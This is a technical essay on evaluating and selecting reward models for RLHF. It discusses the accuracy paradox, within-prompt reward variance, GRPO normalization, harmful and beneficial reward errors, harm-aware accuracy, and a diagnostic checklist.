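This takes the equivalent of eight full runs instead of 12, including a second run for each finalist. Each stage should rank candidates by an independent measure of quality, not the reward. Candidates whose scores differ by less than the noise should advance together, even if that means keeping more than half. The main risk is that a reward model eliminated early may have become the best late in training, or that the early leaders may all overoptimize. Continuing one randomly chosen eliminated run to the end checks for the first problem with little extra compute.

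The finalists reached the last stage partly by luck, so their first scores are likely to be too high. A study should therefore estimate how good the winner is from the repeat runs alone.

Early elimination is a bad way to measure a benchmark's correlation with outcomes, because only the surviving reward models have full-length results, and those results are similar by design. A team that wants to choose a reward model and measure the correlation from the same runs can compute the correlation at the end of the first stage, before any of the 12 policies is dropped. That correlation applies only to short training runs, and with 12 reward models its confidence interval will be wide.

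A team that can afford only six or eight training runs is better off not reporting a correlation as evidence for a benchmark. It can instead test many reward models with best-of-n, train policies with a shortlist of them, and publish every policy's score so that others can add their own reward models to the comparison. Pooling results requires the same starting policy, prompts and outcome measure, but it is probably the most realistic way to get from nine or 17 training runs to the roughly 50 needed to compare two benchmarks.

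## Finding out why a high-ranked reward model trained a worse policy

Nemotron and Skywork led RewardBench but did not improve the policy in Frick and colleagues' experiment, and the top scorer on RewardBench 2 trained one of the worst policies in Malik and colleagues' PPO study. The remedy for a result like this depends on the cause. If the reward model's scores are too close together, changing the training settings may be enough, but a reward model that rewards a serious flaw must be replaced. The policy may also look worse only because of noise, in which case no change is needed.

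### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that policies did best when trained with moderately accurate reward models, not the most accurate ones. They trained three T5 models, each with under a billion parameters, on QA-FEEDBACK, a dataset of ambiguous factual questions that need long answers, with 3,853 questions for training. The reward models were built on Longformer, a language model for long texts, and scored answers for relevance, factuality or completeness.

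The reward models' accuracy varied with how long they had trained, from 2 steps to 5,730. On test data, it ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. Chen and colleagues trained policies against these reward models with PPO, stopped a run if its KL divergence passed a threshold, and graded the policies' answers with three other reward models. They found that a moderately accurate reward model produced the best policy for every task and policy size.

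They attribute this to overfitting. That doesn't fit well with how they measured accuracy, because they used held-out test data, where an overfitted reward model should do worse. The most accurate reward models might still have scored the policies' own answers inaccurately, which the test data wouldn't show.

Chance could also explain the result. If ten reward models for a task were equally good for training, the most accurate one would produce the best policy only one time in ten. It would miss first place in all nine combinations of task and policy size 39% of the time. The graders were also not much more accurate than the reward models they were checking. Their accuracies were 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, at most about a percentage point above the best reward model for each task.

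"Highly accurate" in this study means 69% to 77%, so the result is little help in choosing between reward models that score 85% and 90% today. Chen and colleagues also list their use of a single dataset, T5 policies and a single reward model architecture as limitations. Their study gives reason to doubt that the most accurate reward model is always best, but it doesn't justify looking for a moderately accurate one.

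They noticed that for relevance and completeness, the reward models that trained the best policies gave more variable rewards than the most accurate ones. For factuality, they gave less variable rewards. Later work explains why this variability could matter.

### Scores that are too close together

PPO and similar algorithms make a response more likely if it scores above the policy's average and less likely if it scores below. In the simplest model of a policy, each response has its own adjustable parameter, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Training then pushes the logit of response $y$ by

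$$\text{push}(y) = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the response's current probability and $\bar r$ the policy's average reward on the prompt.

Consider three possible responses to one prompt and two hypothetical reward models, Flat and Steep.

| Response | Probability | Gold reward | Score from Flat | Score from Steep | Push from Flat | Push from Steep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
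| Good | 0.2 | 1 | 2.02 | 1.0 | +0.0022 | +0.148 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0 | 2.01 | 0.0 | +0.0005 | −0.130 |
| Poor | 0.3 | −1 | 2.00 | 0.2 | −0.0027 | −0.018 |

Flat ranks all three pairs correctly. Steep ranks the poor response above the middling one, so its accuracy is 67%. But Flat's scores vary far less over the policy's responses (a variance of 0.00005, compared with 0.14 for Steep), and its updates to the policy are tiny. At the start of training, the gold reward rises 25 times as fast with Steep as with Flat.

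*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves this with a lower bound on training time. The bound depends on the variance of a reward model's scores over the starting policy's responses to each prompt, averaged over the training prompts. The time needed to raise the expected reward on a prompt by a fixed amount is at least proportional to that average raised to the power −1/3, so if the average is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times as long. The bound holds for the gold reward as well as the tested reward, and for any language model that generates text token by token. The proof shows that when the variance is low, the gradient starts out small and can't grow quickly.

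The theorem gives only a minimum, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast progress. For the simple kind of policy in the example, the paper also proves that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model, yet fast with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. Training with the inaccurate model is fast if it scores a single good response far above everything else.

### Variation within and between prompts

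Multiplying Flat's scores by 100 would fix the example, so low variance could just reflect the units a reward model uses. The paper's experiments account for this by putting all reward models on the same scale. For each model, the researchers scored ten responses to each of 500 prompts and rescaled the scores so that all 5,000 together had a standard deviation of 1.

With the total variance fixed at 1, the average variance within prompts is roughly the share of the variation that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. If a reward model has a within-prompt variance of 0.1, about nine tenths of its variation comes from scoring some prompts higher than others. The policy learns nothing from those differences, because training compares responses to the same prompt.

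In the main experiment, the policy was Pythia-2.8B and the gold reward came from ArmoRM. The researchers trained five reward models on different mixes of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, an existing dataset. They made a sixth by dividing the gold reward's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts. This doesn't change the ranking of responses to the same prompt, so the sixth model is perfectly accurate.

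| Reward model | Within-prompt variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on an equal mix | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Flattened gold reward | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the flattened gold reward improved the policy much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. Even the unchanged gold reward was slower than one of the imperfect reward models for the first couple of epochs. Longer training favored the more accurate rewards, because the policy's gold reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell.

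The researchers repeated the experiment with a smaller policy, with different fine-tuning data and with another gold reward. The table gives Pearson correlations after one epoch.

| Setup | Variance and rise in the tested reward | Variance and rise in the gold reward | Variance averaged with accuracy, and rise in the gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
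| Pythia-1B, other fine-tuning data | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, other gold reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |

Variance is a good predictor of how quickly the policy's score from the reward model rises, but a much weaker predictor of how quickly the policy actually improves. Each row also covers only six reward models, one of which was deliberately altered to have low variance. The experiments show convincingly that low variance can make an accurate reward model ineffective for training, but not that this happens often with reward models people would actually download.

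### A different best reward model for each policy

Variance depends on which responses a policy produces, so a reward model can separate one policy's responses well and another's badly. The paper tested this with four public reward models and six policies. The first row of the table gives each reward model's RewardBench score, and the other rows give the rise in gold reward, averaged over three runs.

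| Starting policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench score* | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned | 0.148 | **0.176** | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned | **0.167** | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 0.278 | 0.280 | **0.320** | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | **0.272** | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
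| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | **0.124** | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | **0.099** | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench score came first for four of the six policies, although its lead in the bottom row is within the noise. For the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a reward model that scored 16 points lower on RewardBench did clearly better, and choosing by benchmark score would have lost 13% of the available gain.

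Variance alone would have been a worse guide. For all six policies, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and produced the largest rise in its own score. But it was the least accurate on the policies' own responses, and it produced the smallest rise in gold reward for four of the six.

### What normalizing within each prompt changes

GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each prompt, so every prompt has the same spread and the theorem no longer applies directly. The flattened gold reward should train much the same policy as the unflattened one, because the division cancels the factor of 1,000. The paper's GRPO experiments used only the four public reward models, so this prediction remains untested.

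Normalization doesn't help if all the responses get the same score. If their scores differ only by noise, it amplifies the noise until that prompt counts as much as any other. It also doesn't even out the gaps between scores within a group. Scores of 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 and −10 become 0.56, 0.58, 0.59 and −1.73, so the policy learns to avoid the terrible response but learns almost nothing about which of the other three is best.

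The GRPO experiments apparently used two responses per prompt, as the other runs did. With a group of two, normalization gives the higher-scored response the same positive value and the other the same negative value, whatever the gap between their scores. Apart from the KL penalty, only the order matters. The two GRM reward models were equally accurate on Pythia-1B's own responses, at 70.0%, yet the gold reward rose by 0.131 with one and 0.067 with the other. Neither overall accuracy nor the spread of scores can easily explain that difference, so the remaining candidate is which responses each model gets wrong.

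### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues classify a reward model's errors by their effect on training. Most of the classification follows from the push formula, which multiplies a response's probability by the gap between its score and the average score.

An error is usually benign if the wrong score is still below the policy's average score, because the response will lose probability anyway. It is also benign if the policy produces the response rarely enough, but the maximum safe probability shrinks exponentially with the length of training. A rare flawed response can therefore be harmless in a short run but dominate the policy's output in a long one.

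A reward model that scores a bad response above the best one leads to overoptimization, which is a familiar problem. A smaller error can also harm training. If a bad response is common and the reward model scores it above average but below the best response, the policy may move toward it and get stuck there for a long time.

Beneficial errors are the surprising category. In one of Shang and colleagues' simulations, the best response has a gold reward of 1 and a probability of 5%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, and three bad ones each have a reward of −1 and a probability of 15%. The average reward is 0.05 + 0.40 − 0.45 = 0. With correct scores, the push on the best response is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, and on the mediocre one it is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The mediocre response gains so quickly that the best one at first becomes less likely. Once the policy produces the mediocre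 response almost every time, the average reward is close to 0.8, the best response is only 0.2 above it, and progress almost stops.

Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1. The average falls to −0.9. The push on the best response rises to 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, and the push on the mediocre one becomes 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.05. The policy moves directly toward the best response, even though the reward model has become less accurate.

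Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best response is rare enough. If its starting probability is $p$, the time needed grows at least as fast as $p^{-14/13}$ with correct scores and at most as fast as $p^{-1}$ with the error. Making the best response ten times rarer therefore increases the ratio between the two bounds by only 19%. The real saving may be larger, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a large one at realistic probabilities.

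The theory also covers only one prompt at a time and assumes exact gradients and very small training steps. Its policy is a softmax over fixed features of each response, and the main theorem assumes that different responses share no features. This last assumption is probably the least realistic, because decent and excellent answers have a lot in common, so learning to write a decent one can help with writing an excellent one. Shang and colleagues show that a mediocre response need not cause a delay when the features are similar. If the features are extremely similar, rewarding the mediocre response may be necessary to reach the best one.

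They found some evidence of the effect in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained with GRPO on prompts with two extra instructions, such as starting the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier than the other at the start, partial credit could lead the policy to learn only the easy one. In that setting, the all-or-nothing reward taught the policy both instructions in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. So when good responses are rare, a policy that gets no credit for mediocre ones may learn to produce good ones, or it may learn nothing.

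### Harm-aware accuracy

Ranking accuracy treats all wrong rankings alike. Shang and colleagues propose a variant that forgives those that are unlikely to do harm. An item counts as correct if

$$\max_k r(x, y_k^-) < \max\big\{\, r(x, y^+),\; \bar r(x) \,\big\}$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred response, the $y_k^-$ are the rejected ones, and $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the policy's own responses to the prompt, which they estimate from ten samples. A rejected response may outscore the preferred one as long as it scores below the policy's average.

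| Item | Preferred response | Rejected response | Policy's average | Ranking accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 | Correct | Correct |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | Wrong | Correct |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.0 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.9 | Correct | Correct |

In this invented example, ranking accuracy is 50% and harm-aware accuracy is 75%. Item 2 counts as correct under the harm-aware measure because training would push the rejected response down despite the ranking error. Item 3 still counts as an error because training would push its rejected response up.

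Harm-aware accuracy is always at least as high as ranking accuracy, and a reward model can get 100% by scoring every benchmark response below the policy's average, however badly it ranks them. The metric also adds little for a weak policy, whose average is so low that nearly all ranking errors still count.

### Thirteen reward models and four policies

Shang and colleagues tested harm-aware accuracy with their 156 training runs, three for each combination of policy and reward model. They normalized the rewards in every batch, so differences in overall scale can't explain the results. They measured accuracy on 500 of the training prompts, with ArmoRM as the gold reward. The table gives Spearman correlations with the rise in gold reward, and selection regret as a share of the best available rise, both calculated from the published results.

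| Policy | Correlation, ranking accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware | Regret, ranking accuracy | Regret, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3% | 3% |

The harm-aware version improved the correlations for the two Llama policies and hardly changed them for the other two. Shang and colleagues report that all of its correlations are below 0.4 before rounding. Another variant, which gives more weight to responses the policy is likely to produce, did not help consistently.

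The zeros in the last column could easily change. Ranking accuracy puts OffsetBias first for every policy. Harm-aware accuracy puts GRM-Llama-3.2-3B first for three of them, and it was the best choice for both Llama policies. But its lead over OffsetBias for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct is only two prompts out of 500 (93.0% to 92.6%). For OLMo, where GRM-Llama-3.2-3B was a worse choice than OffsetBias, the lead is a single prompt.

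InternLM2-1.8B shows how much a reward model's results can depend on the policy it trains. It ranks 82.8% of the training pairs correctly, about average for the 13 reward models. It was the best reward model for OLMo and the worst for the other three policies, and it left two of those three far below their starting point. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a GPT-4 judge preferred the trained policy to the untrained one in only 0.9% of comparisons. No score that ignores the policy could have predicted both results. Harm-aware accuracy takes the policy into account, but InternLM2-1.8B's score was still 85% for both Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and OLMo.

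### A checklist

The check for noise comes first because there is nothing to explain if the gap disappears in repeat runs. The check of the outcome measure comes last, but it needs no new training, so it can happen during those runs.

1. Repeat both training runs with new random seeds. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, seven of the 13 reward models led to gains within 0.013 of each other, while repeat runs with a single reward model had standard deviations of up to 0.018. Averages over three runs are steadier than that, but the order of those seven still means very little. Some reward models are also erratic. When Shang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on different prompts, InternLM2-1.8B lowered the gold reward by 0.69 on average with a standard deviation of 0.92, so a single run could have looked either fine or disastrous.

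2. Look for a mismatch in prompts or base model. For the prompts, have both reward models rank graded responses to the prompts used in training. Choosing by accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts would have raised the regret for all four policies, for example from 16% to 25% for OLMo. For the base model, train a new reward model with the same recipe on the policy's own base and repeat the run. The mismatch that Malik and colleagues suspected may not be the whole story, though. A reward model that they released, built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, came tenth or lower out of 13 with every policy in this study, including the two Llama ones.

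3. Measure the spread of scores on the policy's own responses. Ten responses to each of a few hundred prompts are enough. Rescale each reward model's scores to the same overall standard deviation, then compare the average variance within prompts and count the prompts where the scores are nearly identical. A reward model with too little spread leaves a recognizable trace in training, since the reward and the KL divergence barely move. Normalizing within each prompt or training for longer may fix it. Repeat the measurement partway through the run as well. If the spread has collapsed while the reward is still well below that of the best early samples, the policy may be stuck on a mediocre kind of response, and reading twenty samples should show which kind.

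4. Plot the reward and an independent measure of quality for every saved checkpoint. If quality rises and then falls while the reward keeps rising, the reward model may be usable with a stronger KL penalty or an earlier stop. Compare the two reward models at their best checkpoints before rejecting either. If quality falls from the first checkpoint, stopping earlier won't help, and the reward model is probably wrong about responses the policy already produces often.

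5. Grade the finished policies again with a different measure. Shang and colleagues did this for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by replacing ArmoRM with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the gold reward. Five other Skywork-Reward-V2 models had ranked between fifth and ninth under ArmoRM. Under the Skywork gold reward, the same five took the top five places. If a reward model's policy looks bad only to a grader from a rival family, the fault may lie with the grader, and a few hundred human comparisons are the simplest way to find out.
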